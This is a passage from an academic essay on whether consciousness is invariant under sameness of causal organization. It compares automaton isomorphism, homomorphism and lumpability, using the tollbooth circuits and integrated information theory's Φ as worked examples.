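# When Two Automata Have the Same Causal Organization: Isomorphism, Bisimulation, Causal Abstraction and Consciousness

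## The claim that experience depends on causal organization

Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes flinching, complaint and a wish for it to stop. Neurons play that role in people, and silicon chips or another material might play it elsewhere. The idea suits learning and perception, which are things a system does. It is harder to apply to conscious experiences, such as seeing the redness of a red shirt or feeling the throb of a headache, because it is not obvious that a state with the right role must also be felt.

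In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, David Chalmers (1995) defends a principle of organizational invariance. If a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same fine-grained functional organization has experiences of exactly the same kind. A functional organization, also called a causal organization, specifies the number of components, the possible states of each component, how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the earlier states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components. Nothing else about the components matters. The principle implies that if a silicon network had the same organization as a brain at the level of its neurons, and the two were in matching states, being the network would feel just like being the brain.

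Chalmers means this principle as a law of nature, so being able to imagine an unconscious copy of a brain doesn't refute it. It would be refuted by an actual system that shared a conscious being's organization but felt nothing (absent qualia, "qualia" being the felt qualities of experience) or had a different kind of experience, such as blue where the original has red (inverted qualia). Chalmers argues against both possibilities with thought experiments in which chips replace neurons a few at a time. As Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle is also only conditional, so it could be true even if nothing but living neurons could reproduce a brain's organization.

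The claim depends on what counts as the same causal organization. Chalmers grants that a physical system has an organization at many levels. A brain's components might be its two hemispheres at a coarse level and its individual neurons at a finer one. The principle requires a level fine enough to fix the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. Chalmers thinks the neural level is probably fine enough, and that a coarser one might be. But more than one description of a system can meet this minimum requirement. Two systems, even very small machines, may match under one such description and differ under another. Nothing definite then follows about their experience until someone decides which match counts.

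### One machine, two descriptions

A finite-state automaton (FSA) has finite sets of internal states, inputs and outputs, and a rule that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. Its states are labels with no inner parts.

Take a two-bit shift register. At each tick the first bit copies the input, the second bit copies what the first bit held before the tick, and the old value of the second bit goes out as the output. Every input therefore comes out again two ticks later. The register has four states:

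| State | First bit, second bit | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | A | C | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | A | C | 1 |
| C | 1, 0 | B | D | 0 |
| D | 1, 1 | B | D | 1 |

Removing the column of bits leaves the FSA, which has four labels and eight transitions. The FSA does not show that C and D have the same first bit, because its states are not divided into bits.

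A combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) keeps the column. Its state is a list of component values, here [S1, S2], and each component has its own update rule. For the shift register, the next S1 is the input, the next S2 is the present S1, and the output is the present S2. These rules yield the same eight transitions and also specify that the second component depends on the first but not the reverse.

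Chalmers (2012) notes in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that every finite CSA has a corresponding FSA with the same input-output behavior, so finite CSAs cannot compute anything that FSAs cannot. He prefers CSAs because they represent how the parts of a system interact, and he proposes using them to make the notion of causal organization precise.

### When a physical system implements an automaton

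An automaton is an abstract object, and Chalmers calls the relation between it and a physical device "implementation". For a device to implement an FSA, there must be a mapping from its physical states to the automaton's states, and likewise for inputs and outputs. Many physical states may map to one formal state, since a closed relay is still closed when it is slightly warmer. The mapping must also respect every transition. For the shift register, this means that eight conditionals must hold. One is that if the device were in any state that maps to C and received an input that maps to 0, this would reliably cause it to enter a state that maps to B and emit an output that maps to 0.

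The conditionals cover transitions that never happen. Even if a register only ever receives zeros, it must be true that a 1 would have sent it from A to C. Much of Chalmers's reply to Hilary Putnam, who argued that an ordinary rock implements every FSA, depends on this requirement.

For a CSA, Chalmers also requires each component to correspond to its own physical region. Consider a relay register with two relays, one for each bit, and a single wheel with four positions, A to D, which a mechanism turns from one position to the next as the table prescribes. Both implement the FSA. Without the condition on regions, the wheel would also satisfy every rule of the CSA, even though it has only one moving part. Let "the first bit is 1" mean that the wheel is at C or D, and let "the second bit is 1" mean that it is at B or D. Input 1 always sends the wheel to C or D, so the first "bit" copies the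 input. From C or D the wheel always goes to B or D, so the second "bit" copies the first.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, gives the general form of this argument. Unless the components of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) must be independent in some way, anything that implements the corresponding finite-state automaton (FSA) also implements the CSA, so the CSA's extra structure makes no difference. If independence is required, the wheel does not implement the CSA, because its two "bits" are two ways of grouping the positions of one part.

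Chalmers has a further reason to find FSAs too loose. One automaton could output zero whatever number it receives, while another tests each number exhaustively for primality and then outputs zero whatever the result. A device that implements the first also implements the second if it has a memory that keeps every input and a dial that stays where someone sets it. Each input history leaves the device in a different physical state, so we can map each of these states to the state the prime tester would have reached after the same inputs. Yet the device does no arithmetic. A CSA is much harder to implement. With 1,000 components of ten values each, it has 10^1000 possible states, and a device must satisfy at least one conditional for each.

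The account has unresolved problems, some of which Chalmers lists. Requiring each component to occupy a separate physical region may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves a stored value from place to place while the program treats it as one variable. The account also still allows some absurd devices to count as implementations. If each of three components stores a copy of the entire previous state and input, the device can count as implementing any three-component CSA, though it triples in size at every tick and would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after a hundred ticks. Chalmers thinks a correct account should exclude this device but leaves the exact condition open.

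Two critics object to the general approach. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argues that translation into a CSA loses features of other kinds of computer. A Turing machine has a head that acts and a tape that holds data, but in the CSA version both are entries in one long list, and nothing requires different kinds of physical part to play the two roles. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, describes an engineer who is asked to build an elevator to an architect's state table and delivers a stationary box with a red light that switches on and off when the elevator should change floors. The box has the right pattern of transitions but isn't an elevator, and Rescorla concludes that mirroring a formal structure is not always enough to implement a model. That seems correct about elevators, but it does little to undermine organizational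 invariance, which holds that experience, unlike travel between floors, does not depend on what the states are apart from their pattern. Sprevak's objection matters more if translation also loses differences in the pattern itself, such as which operations count as a single step.

### Finer and coarser relations

Having the same organization ought to be an equivalence relation. Every system has the same organization as itself. If X has the same organization as Y, then Y has the same organization as X. If X has the same organization as Y, and Y has the same organization as Z, then X has the same organization as Z. An equivalence relation sorts systems into groups, with each system in exactly one.

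Some useful relations between systems can hold in only one direction. A shift register with a third bit, which copies the second and affects nothing, contains everything needed for the two-bit CSA, but two relays cannot supply the third bit. Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, builds a theory of implementation on a relation of this kind. As Shagrir summarizes it in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, one automaton is at most as complex as another, roughly, if every physical system that implements the second also implements the first. Such relations can order systems by how much structure they have, but they give a kind of sameness only when they hold in both directions.

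One relation is finer than another if every pair of systems that stands in it also stands in the other, which is then the coarser of the two. Add two more devices to the relay register and the wheel. The valve register has two water valves in place of the relays. The recorder stores every input it has ever received, starting with two zeros, and outputs the last entry but one each time a new input arrives. Which devices belong with the relay register depends on how much has to match:

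| What must match | Devices in the same group as the relay register |
|---|---|
| Each part and its update rule | Valve register |
| Whole states, one to one, and their transitions | Valve register, wheel |
| Only the outputs, for every sequence of inputs | Valve register, wheel, recorder |

The wheel drops out of the top row because it has one part, and the recorder drops out of the middle row because it has more than four states.

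A property is invariant under a relation if any two systems that stand in the relation either both have the property or both lack it. Chalmers calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves the causal organization, such as stretching the system or replacing a neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Flying is not an organizational invariant, since an airplane on the ground can have the same organization as one in the air. Digestion is not one either, because if we replaced the gut's parts with metal ones that preserve the causal pattern, eventually nothing would break down food. Chalmers claims that experience, unlike flying and digestion, is an organizational invariant.

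Invariance under a coarser relation is always a stronger claim than invariance under a finer one. Any two systems related by the finer relation are also related by the coarser one, so a property that is invariant under the coarser relation is also invariant under the finer one. The converse does not hold in general, because the coarser relation also relates systems that the finer one does not, and these may differ in the property.

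Nobody supposes that a shift register feels anything, but the same comparisons can be made with a brain in place of the relay register. Someone who holds that systems matching part by part have the same experience must accept that a brain and a copy with a chip in place of each neuron have the same experience. If matching whole states is enough, then a brain-sized version of the wheel, with one undivided part that steps through a vast number of positions, also has that experience. If matching outputs is enough, so does anything that would behave like the person, including recorders. Chalmers finds it troubling that an infinite lookup table, which merely lists an output for every possible series of inputs, might be as conscious as a person.

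The wheel also shows why the "fine enough grain" clause does not settle whether two systems have the same organization. The four-state table fixes everything the relay register will ever do. If any description that fixes behavior were good enough, the wheel and the relays would have the same organization, and the parts would not matter to the principle. Chalmers clearly does not want this, as he turned to CSAs because undivided states have too little structure for a mind. But the CSA, rather than the clause about behavior, excludes the wheel.

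Whether a system is conscious and what its experience is like could also be invariant under different relations. Any relation that preserves the kind of experience also preserves its presence, but a coarser relation might preserve only its presence.

### Implementing an automaton and having the same organization

Knowing when a device implements an automaton, which is an abstract object, is not enough to determine when two devices or two automata have the same organization.

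Two systems can implement the same automaton without having the same organization. Every system implements the automaton with a single state, so if sharing an automaton were enough, all systems would have the same organization. Excluding trivial automata does not help much. A computer that runs a text editor and a clock program shares one automaton with a computer that runs only the editor, and another with a computer that runs only the clock. All three would then have the same organization, although the last two need have nothing interesting in common.

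Shagrir illustrates the difficulty with an electrical gate that emits more than 5 volts when both inputs exceed 5 volts, less than 2.5 when both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. The gate implements AND if only voltages above 5 count as 1, and OR if all voltages above 2.5 do. An ordinary gate with two voltage levels also implements AND, but its full table covers four combinations of input levels, while the table for Shagrir's gate covers nine. Shagrir argues that combining such gates could produce a system that implements two complex automata at once, and so perhaps has two minds. Chalmers accepts that this could happen and suggests that mental properties belong to a pair of a system and a CSA that it implements. If so, comparing two systems requires first choosing a description of each.

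A theory of implementation can list the devices that satisfy each automaton's description and still leave open when two different automata specify the same organization. For example, the plain shift register has two bits and four states, while the version with a third bit that affects nothing has eight states. The theory may not settle whether the extra bit is a difference in organization. Scheutz's theory leaves a similar gap. Its definition of implementation cannot distinguish systems that match state for state from systems that only match each other step by step, and Scheutz regards the consequences for functionalism as unclear.

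The main candidates for a relation of sameness between automata are isomorphism of whole states, isomorphism of parts, homomorphism, lumpability, bisimulation, the looser equivalences based on traces, and causal abstraction. They come from automata theory, the study of concurrent processes and the theory of causal models.

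## Isomorphism of whole states and isomorphism of parts

An isomorphism is a one-to-one correspondence that includes every element on both sides. Two automata can correspond state by state or part by part. The wheel and the relay register correspond only state by state, but that case is easy because the wheel has one part and the register has two. The harder cases are pairs of machines that have the same number of parts, and the same number of values per part, but still correspond only state by state.

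Suppose machines M and N accept the same inputs and give the same outputs. A global isomorphism is a one-to-one map h from the states of M onto the states of N such that, for every state q and every input i,

h(next state of M from q on i) = next state of N from h(q) on i,

and M in state q gives the same output on i as N in state h(q). We can let M take a step and then translate the result into a state of N, or translate first and let N take the step. Both routes must end in the same state.

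A component-wise isomorphism requires M and N to be combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) with the same number of components. It pairs each component of M with one component of N, and it gives each pair a dictionary, which is a one-to-one map from the values of the component in M to the values of its partner in N. Translating every component of a state s with its own dictionary gives a state of N, h(s). The condition is that, for every component k, every state s and every input i,

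translation of (next value of k from s on i) = next value of k's partner from h(s) on i,

and that the outputs agree as before. The relay register and the valve register meet this condition if we pair each relay with the valve in the same position and translate "closed relay" as "open valve".

Every component-wise isomorphism yields a global one, because the condition above consists of one equation per component, and together these equations imply that the whole next state of M translates into the whole next state of N. A global isomorphism need not be component-wise, because it may rearrange states in any way that respects the transitions, and most rearrangements do not come from translating one part at a time.

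*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) gives an example with two bits. In the AND/OR circuit, the first bit becomes 1 if both bits were 1, and the second becomes 1 if at least one was. In the COPY/OR circuit, the first bit keeps its value and the second follows the same OR rule.

| State | Next state, AND/OR circuit | Next state, COPY/OR circuit |
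|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 |

Each circuit has three states that never change and a fourth, 10, that changes into one of them. A global isomorphism swaps 01 with 11 and leaves 00 and 10 unchanged. No component-wise isomorphism exists, because both bits of the AND/OR circuit depend on both bits, while the first bit of the COPY/OR circuit depends only on itself.

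This argument works in general. A bit j depends on a bit k if two states that differ only in k lead to different next values of j. Drawing an arrow from k to j for every such dependence gives the circuit's interaction graph. A component-wise isomorphism between circuits of bits can only reorder the bits and flip some of them (exchange their 0s and 1s), so it carries every arrow to an arrow. Two circuits whose graphs have different shapes therefore cannot match part by part. *Analogous Dynamics of Boolean Network* (2014) proves, for networks that update one component at a time, that flipping a component may change the signs of individual arrows but not the sign of any feedback loop.

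Global isomorphism does not preserve the graph of which bits depend on which. Picard Marchetto and Richard (2021), in *Isomorphic Boolean networks and dense interaction graphs*, point out that isomorphic networks have the same number of fixed states, the same number and length of cycles, and the same settling time, yet one network with n bits can have a single arrow while another has all n². They prove that for five or more bits, every network except the constant ones and the one that leaves every state unchanged has a globally isomorphic version in which every bit depends on every bit, and another in which at least one arrow is missing. The state diagram still limits the wiring somewhat, since for every n they find a network whose isomorphic versions all have at least n²/9 arrows.

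### The tollbooth

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, apply the distinction to a tollbooth that must lift its barrier after eight quarters. Its finite-state automaton (FSA) has eight states, A to H. Each quarter moves it to the next state, and a quarter in state H returns it to A and lifts the barrier. Without a coin, the state stays the same.

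They build the tollbooth twice, each time from three flip-flops, or one-bit memory devices. The two circuits differ in which bit pattern stands for which state. Both use 000 for A, because the barrier responds to that pattern.

| State | Feedback circuit | Ripple counter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 000 | 000 |
| B | 110 | 100 |
| C | 010 | 010 |
| D | 101 | 110 |
| E | 111 | 001 |
| F | 011 | 101 |
| G | 001 | 011 |
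| H | 100 | 111 |

In the ripple counter, each coin flips the first bit. The second bit flips if the first was 1, and the third flips if the first two were both 1. This is ordinary binary counting with the lowest digit on the left. The first bit depends only on itself, the second on the first two, and the third on all three, so influence between bits runs only from left to right.

Hanson and Walker chose the labels of the feedback circuit at random, and the rules are less tidy. When a coin arrives:

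- The first bit, if it is 0, becomes 1 unless the other two are both 1. If it is 1, it stays 1 only when the second is 0 and the third is 1.
- The second bit becomes 1 if all three bits are 0, or if the first is 1 and at least one of the others is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0.
- The third bit copies the second if the first is 0, and keeps its own value if the first is 1.

Every bit in this circuit depends on all three bits, which gives it nine arrows, while the ripple counter has six. Reordering or flipping bits therefore cannot turn one circuit into the other. Mapping state A to A, B to B and so on is still a global isomorphism, because both circuits step through the same eight states on the same inputs.

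Someone with access to the flip-flops could tell the circuits apart by flipping one bit. Flipping the third bit of the ripple counter always moves the count by four, exchanging A with E, B with F, C with G and D with H. In the feedback circuit, flipping the third bit exchanges A with G, B with E, C with F and D with H, so the size of the error depends on the state. A driver would notice no difference between the tollbooths until a flip-flop failed, after which they would miscount in different ways.

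Hanson and Walker found the labels for the ripple counter by looking for groups of states that move together. The states A, C, E and G always lead to one of B, D, F and H, and vice versa, so one bit can record the machine's current group independently of the other bits. Each group of four splits into pairs that also move together, which gives the second bit. The third bit distinguishes the two states in each pair.

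This procedure does not work for every machine, such as one with eight states in which seven form a cycle and the eighth never changes. A one-way circuit on three bits needs a first bit that depends only on itself. That bit divides the states into two groups of four that either stay put or swap at every step, so each group is back where it began after two steps. But taking two steps at a time around a cycle of seven eventually reaches all seven states, so all seven would have to belong to the same group of four, which is impossible. This machine therefore needs feedback to run on three bits. Hanson and Walker accept that some eight-state computations are like this, so their pairs of same-sized circuits exist only for some computations.

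### Counting the organizations behind one diagram

Many circuits besides the two tollbooths have this state diagram. A three-bit circuit that cycles through all its states arranges the eight bit patterns in a ring. We can start the ring at 000 and put the other seven patterns in any order, so there are 7! = 5,040 such circuits, and any two of them are globally isomorphic.

A component-wise isomorphism can reorder the three bits in 3! = 6 ways and flip any of them in 2³ = 8 combinations, which gives 48 possibilities. Each circuit therefore matches at most 48 of the 5,040 circuits part by part, counting itself, so the circuits that share this one diagram have at least 5,040/48 = 105 different component-wise organizations.

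The exact number is 120, because some circuits match fewer than 48. The ripple counter is one of them, since flipping its third bit throughout leaves its rules unchanged. These figures leave out the barrier. If a match must also preserve which pattern lifts the barrier, there are 8 × 5,040 = 40,320 machines to sort. Every reordering or flipping, except the one that does nothing, changes the ring, the marked pattern or both. Every group therefore has 48 members, and the number of groups rises to 840.

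The gap widens quickly with the number of bits. The sixteen states of four bits can be arranged in a ring in 15! ways, and there are 384 ways to reorder and flip the bits, so at least 3.4 billion component-wise organizations share the state diagram of a sixteen-state counter. If experience must be the same in all systems with the same state diagram, the differences between these organizations cannot affect it.

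### What integrated information theory implies about the circuits

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues, implies that such differences do affect experience. The theory starts from features that its proponents think every experience has, such as unity. For example, we do not see the left half of a scene separately from the right half. They then require the physical system to have a matching feature. For unity, its parts must affect one another in a way that cannot be reduced to the effects of separate pieces.

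The measure Φ quantifies this. Roughly, we find the cut between parts of the system that makes the least difference, and measure how much of the system's causal structure is lost. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero. Each cut blocks influence from one side to the other but not in the reverse direction. Any purely one-way circuit therefore has a Φ of zero, because we can always cut in a direction in which no influence flows.

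Hanson and Walker calculated Φ for both tollbooths and found that it is above zero in every state of the feedback circuit and zero in every state of the ripple counter. According to IIT, one tollbooth therefore has some minimal degree of experience and the other has none, even though their states, transitions and outputs all match.

Proponents of IIT accept such verdicts and publish their own examples. In *Causal Composition*, Albantakis and Tononi (2019) examined all 40,320 three-bit systems in which every state has exactly one predecessor, including the 5,040 rings. They use "causal composition" to mean how subsets of a system constrain the past and future states of other subsets. They found that a simplified version of Φ varies widely among the rings. In one example, two of the three bits each copy or invert a single bit, and the simplified Φ is zero. In another, every bit computes a more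 complicated function of all three, and the simplified Φ is 1.50 bits.

They explain this by distinguishing between knowing the whole state and having a mechanism that responds to part of it. An outside observer who knows a ring's current state can work out the next value of every bit. Inside the system, they argue, information about a subset of the bits is available only if some element or group of elements responds to that subset. The rings all carry three bits of information about their next state, but they differ in how much of it their parts make explicit.

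Running a system backwards can also change the result. The reverse of a ring is also a ring and so has the same diagram, yet over half of the reversible systems differ from their reverses in simplified Φ, the total information that their subsets specify, or both. The ripple counter differs in neither, because flipping all three of its bits turns counting up into counting down, so it matches its reverse part by part.

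The current version of the theory, presented in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), uses two quantities where the earlier version had one. System integrated information, φₛ, measures how irreducible the system is as a whole. Φ, which measures the quantity of experience, is now the sum of the irreducible causal contributions of all the system's subsets, together with the overlaps between them. The paper analyzes three coin counters much like the tollbooths, all with the same state diagram and all in the state 100.

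| Counter | φₛ | Φ | Verdict on IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 21.01 | One conscious entity with a fairly rich structure |
| Second | 2 | 3.64 | One conscious entity with a sparser structure |
| Third | 0 | None as a whole | Two separate, minimal entities |

The first two counters show that feedback is not the only thing that matters. Both are irreducible, but one has nearly six times the Φ of the other and a different structure, and in IIT the structure determines what the experience is like. The third has only one-way connections from one unit to the other two. Under IIT it is still not wholly unconscious, because it contains two small complexes. So a proponent of IIT and a whole-state functionalist disagree about the amount of experience, its character and the number of subjects, as well as whether there is any experience at all.

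### Whether relabelling can change experience

Hanson and Walker think these verdicts count against IIT. In their 2019 paper, they propose that any measure of consciousness must be invariant under isomorphisms of the state diagram. They argue that a state gets its meaning from the states that lead to it and the states it leads to, and that its pattern of bits is an arbitrary name. They compare the two encodings to one sentence spoken in two languages. The feedback circuit and its one-way counterpart differ only by a permutation of these names. Since every transition is the same, they ask what the circuit with a positive Φ could experience that the other does not.

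The comparison with language fits diagrams better than circuits. In a diagram, 110 is a name that we can erase and replace, but in a circuit it means that two particular flip-flops are on and a third is off, and we can change it only by changing the wires. This is why flipping the third bit has different effects in the two tollbooths. These differences are physical and causal, whether or not they matter to experience.

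The names also matter to anything that reads one part of the machine. Albantakis and Tononi describe a three-bit "agent" whose environment is a fourth bit that changes whenever the agent is in state 111. Replacing the agent with another three-bit system that has an equivalent diagram generally changes the behavior of the whole, unless we also rewire the environment. Even then, the most integrated group of bits may no longer be the original agent. Hanson and Walker avoid the problem by fixing A as 000 in both circuits, and they note that one could generally reprogram the barrier to recognize a different pattern. Allowing this is harmless for a barrier that reads one state, but it assumes much more for a brain, where thousands of other neurons read each neuron's output.

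The same example bears on Hanson and Walker's suggestion that natural selection cannot favor Φ as such, because it selects for what a system computes and Φ depends on how the system encodes the computation. But an organism usually cannot rewire its surroundings to suit a new encoding, so some encodings will serve it better than others. Hanson and Walker's examples have only one kind of input, and they acknowledge that this is why nothing in the environment favors one encoding over another.

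The 2020 paper supports the criterion with a different argument, about testing. We cannot observe another system's experience, so a test of a theory compares its prediction with what an observer infers from other evidence, usually behavior such as falling asleep or reporting a color. If the observer's inference depends only on the functional states in the FSA, the observer must reach the same conclusion about both tollbooths. IIT predicts a difference between them, so it must be wrong about at least one. Its defenders could instead draw the inference from the component structure. But IIT's prediction also comes from that structure, so the two could never disagree and no test could count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, prove a general version of this dilemma. Any minimally informative theory of consciousness is already false if inference and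 prediction are independent, and unfalsifiable if they are strictly dependent.

Hanson and Walker conclude that a theory's predictions must not vary with anything below the level at which observers draw their inferences. Group complexity is their example of a measure that meets this criterion. Krohn and Rhodes proved that any finite automaton can run as a one-way cascade of simple components, and group complexity counts the components of a certain kind that the cascade needs. Since it is a property of the computation, both tollbooths get the same value. Researchers could test it by checking whether it falls during sleep. Hanson and Walker admit that it seems much too simple to capture conscious experience, so it serves only to show that the criterion can be met.

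One reply to the argument from testing is that the choice of evidence already depends on a theory. In the journal version of their paper, Hanson and Walker grant that no inference procedure is neutral between theories, and that a scientist can always give up the assumptions behind the inference instead of those behind the prediction. Inferring experience from behavior assumes that experience goes with behavior, which is false if IIT is true. If so, the tollbooths show only that IIT conflicts with a functionalist way of detecting consciousness, which was already clear.

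A second reply is that the argument supports a stronger conclusion than the one Hanson and Walker draw. They treat input-output behavior as if it determined the FSA, but the relay register and the recorder give the same outputs with different numbers of states. An observer who sees only behavior cannot tell them apart. If predictions must be invariant under everything such an observer cannot detect, then they must be invariant under sameness of outputs, which is a much coarser relation than global isomorphism. Someone who wants to require invariance only under global isomorphism needs a further reason why internal states count as evidence when the arrangement of parts does not. This is easy to miss with the tollbooths because they share both their outputs and their states.

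Defenders of IIT can also reject the charge of inconsistency. Hanson and Walker complain that IIT's proponents treat sleep and verbal reports as evidence in the laboratory but dismiss behavior when they discuss one-way machines. But human brains are much alike, and trusting people's reports does not commit anyone to trusting the same reports from a system with a different organization. On this defense, though, no experiment on people bears directly on whether the ripple counter lacks something that the feedback circuit has. Albantakis and colleagues present such verdicts as extrapolations from a theory that they think explains human experience well, so the verdicts can be no more credible than that theory.

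Critics doubt that this is enough. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), written by a large group of researchers and published in *Nature Neuroscience*, calls the theory's core claims untestable even in principle. On the other side, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) lists practical, methodological and philosophical objections to the related "unfolding argument", which relies on the fact that a system without feedback can reproduce the behavior of any system with it. The toy circuits show precisely what this dispute about method is about, but they do not settle it.

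The weakest step in IIT's case is the inference from unity in experience to irreducibility in the wiring. We can agree that an experience is a single whole and still ask why this requires feedback between flip-flops. Hanson and Walker note that someone could accept all of the theory's starting points about experience and still reject Φ as the measure of them, and that its proponents have revised the measure several times. The proponents reply that they are looking for the best physical counterpart of each feature of experience, and they cite evidence from brains. For example, the cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex but consists of largely separate modules, and it appears to contribute nothing to consciousness. This supports the idea that integration matters in brains, but it does not show that one-way wiring rules out experience in a machine with the same whole-state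 dynamics.

### Chalmers's reason for caring about parts

Chalmers also holds that the organization of the parts matters, but his reason is that mental properties depend on the pattern of interaction among the parts, not that experience is unified. His definition of a CSA does not require feedback, so a one-way circuit also counts as a CSA.

The two tollbooths implement different three-bit CSAs, so Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance doesn't imply that they have the same experience. It doesn't imply that their experiences differ either, because it allows systems with different organizations to have the same experience. IIT, by contrast, gives a definite answer.

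Chalmers and proponents of IIT agree about systems that match part by part. Φ depends only on how each unit's next state depends on the states of the units, so relabeling the units or their values cannot change it. If we replaced every flip-flop in the feedback circuit with a different device that followed the same rule, both would expect no change in experience, provided they agreed on what the units are.

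They often disagree on that. Chalmers holds that implementing the right computation is enough for a mind, and his components can be the variables of a running program as long as each has its own physical counterpart. According to Albantakis and colleagues, a digital computer might do everything a person does and experience nothing, or nothing like what the person experiences, because of how its hardware is organized. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to conscious AI, describes the difference similarly. In IIT, causal power depends on the physical connections, regardless of what a computer runs virtually at a higher level.

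A defender of whole states can also reply to Chalmers. His examples against FSAs, such as the memory and dial that pass for a prime tester, count as implementations only because of a contrived mapping. The tollbooths, by contrast, each move through eight distinct physical states and really count coins. We could rule out the contrived mappings by some other condition and still hold that the state diagram is all that matters. Chalmers can answer that the brain-sized wheel remains a problem. But this answer relies on the judgment that such a wheel would not share the brain's experience, which someone who takes the state diagram to be decisive will not accept.

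Whether two systems are component-wise isomorphic also depends on what we list as their parts. Hanson and Walker distinguish a third level of description below the FSA and the CSA, which specifies the logic gates between the flip-flops. The same three-bit rules can run on AND, OR and NOT gates or entirely on NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. If the flip-flops are the only parts, these two versions of the ripple counter are component-wise isomorphic. If the gates are parts as well, they are not, since one version contains kinds of gate that the other lacks. Requiring a level fine enough to fix behavior does not decide between the two lists, just as it did not decide between the wheel and the relays. IIT has a rule for choosing the units, which favors the set with the most integrated information, but only those who accept the theory can use this rule.

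## Homomorphism, coarse-graining and lumpability

A description of the ripple counter that includes its logic gates has more possible states than one that includes only its flip-flops. Both describe the same machine, but no isomorphism can match them, because a one-to-one match requires equal numbers of states. Similarly, a molecule-by-molecule description of a brain has more possible states than a neuron-by-neuron one. To relate such descriptions, we need a map that can send many states to one.

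Let M and N be automata with the same inputs. A map h from the states of M onto the states of N is a homomorphism if, for every state q of M and every input i,

h(next state of M from q on i) = next state of N from h(q) on i.

This is the equation for a global isomorphism, except that h no longer has to be one-to-one. Many definitions also require the outputs to match. Leaving out that requirement at first shows how weak a constraint the equation is by itself.

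If we forget the shift register's second bit, states A and B both become 0 and states C and D both become 1. Input 0 sends all four states to A or B, and input 1 sends all four to C or D, so the smaller machine, a single bit that copies its input, can run without the forgotten bit. Forgetting the first bit doesn't work. A and C both have 0 as their second bit, but input 0 sends A to A, whose second bit is 0, and C to B, whose second bit is 1. The second bit and the input therefore don't determine the next second bit.

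Every homomorphism h sorts the states of M into blocks, with two states in the same block if h sends them to the same state. This partition is lumpable, meaning that for each input, all the states in a block move to the same block. Conversely, the blocks of any lumpable partition are the states of an automaton, and M maps homomorphically onto it. Hanson and Walker call lumpable partitions "preserved partitions".

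Lumpable partitions can be rare. There are 4,140 ways to sort the eight states of the tollbooth into blocks, and four of them are lumpable. These correspond to counting coins modulo 8, 4 or 2, or not counting them at all. Each coin moves every block exactly onto a block, so all the blocks must have the same size, and that size must divide eight. A cycle of seven states has two lumpable partitions out of 877, because seven is prime. One keeps every state separate and the other puts them all in one block.

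### Merging states in a random machine

A Markov chain is a machine whose next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the corresponding condition for chains. A partition is lumpable if any two states in the same block have the same total probability of moving to each block. Consider a chain with three states:

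| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose we merge a and b. From a, the probability of landing somewhere in the merged block is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. From b, it is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The two totals agree, so the partition is lumpable and gives a chain with two states:

| From | To {a, b} | To c |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.5 | 0.5 |
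| c | 0.4 | 0.6 |

States a and b still behave differently inside the block, since the chain moves to b twice as often from a as from b. Merging them hides this difference. No other pair can merge. States a and c cannot because the probability of moving to b is 0.4 from a but 0.2 from c, and states b and c cannot because the probability of moving to a is 0.3 from b but 0.2 from c.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) notes that merging states a and b in any three-state chain requires only that the probability of moving to c be the same from both. Randomly chosen probabilities would almost never meet this condition exactly, which is why near-lumpable partitions matter for real systems.

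### Everything maps onto one state

Homomorphism is not an equivalence relation, because it can hold in only one direction. The shift register maps onto the one-bit machine, but the reverse is impossible because two states cannot map onto four.

The most extreme case is the automaton with a single state. If we ignore outputs, the map that sends every state of any automaton to that one state is a homomorphism, because both sides of the equation always equal that state.

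If two systems had the same experience whenever one mapped homomorphically onto the other, a person with a headache would have the same experience as a person in dreamless sleep, because both map onto the one-state automaton and so would share its experience. The same argument applies to any two systems, so either all systems would have the same experience or none would have any.

Lumpability has the same problem. If we put all the states in one block, every state has probability 1 of moving to a state in that block, so this partition is always lumpable. We therefore learn nothing about a system from its lumpability unless we require the partition to keep some states distinct.

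Requiring a map to preserve outputs can rule out many mergers. The tollbooth lifts its barrier only when a coin arrives while it is in state H, so a map that preserves this output cannot put H in a block with any other state. Since all the blocks have the same size, every other state must also have its own block, which leaves only the full eight-state description. In the three-state chain, if a lamp lights only in c, we can still merge a and b without losing any information about the lamp. If it lights only in a, no merger is possible.

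A functionalist who cares about what happens inside a system needs a map between systems to preserve more than outputs. The recorder stores its entire input history, and forgetting all but the last two entries maps it onto the relay register while preserving every output. If experience were invariant under output-preserving homomorphisms, the recorder would share whatever experience the register had. To avoid this conclusion, the functionalist must say which internal distinctions the map has to preserve, and the homomorphism equation does not help with that choice.

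### Refinement and coarse-graining

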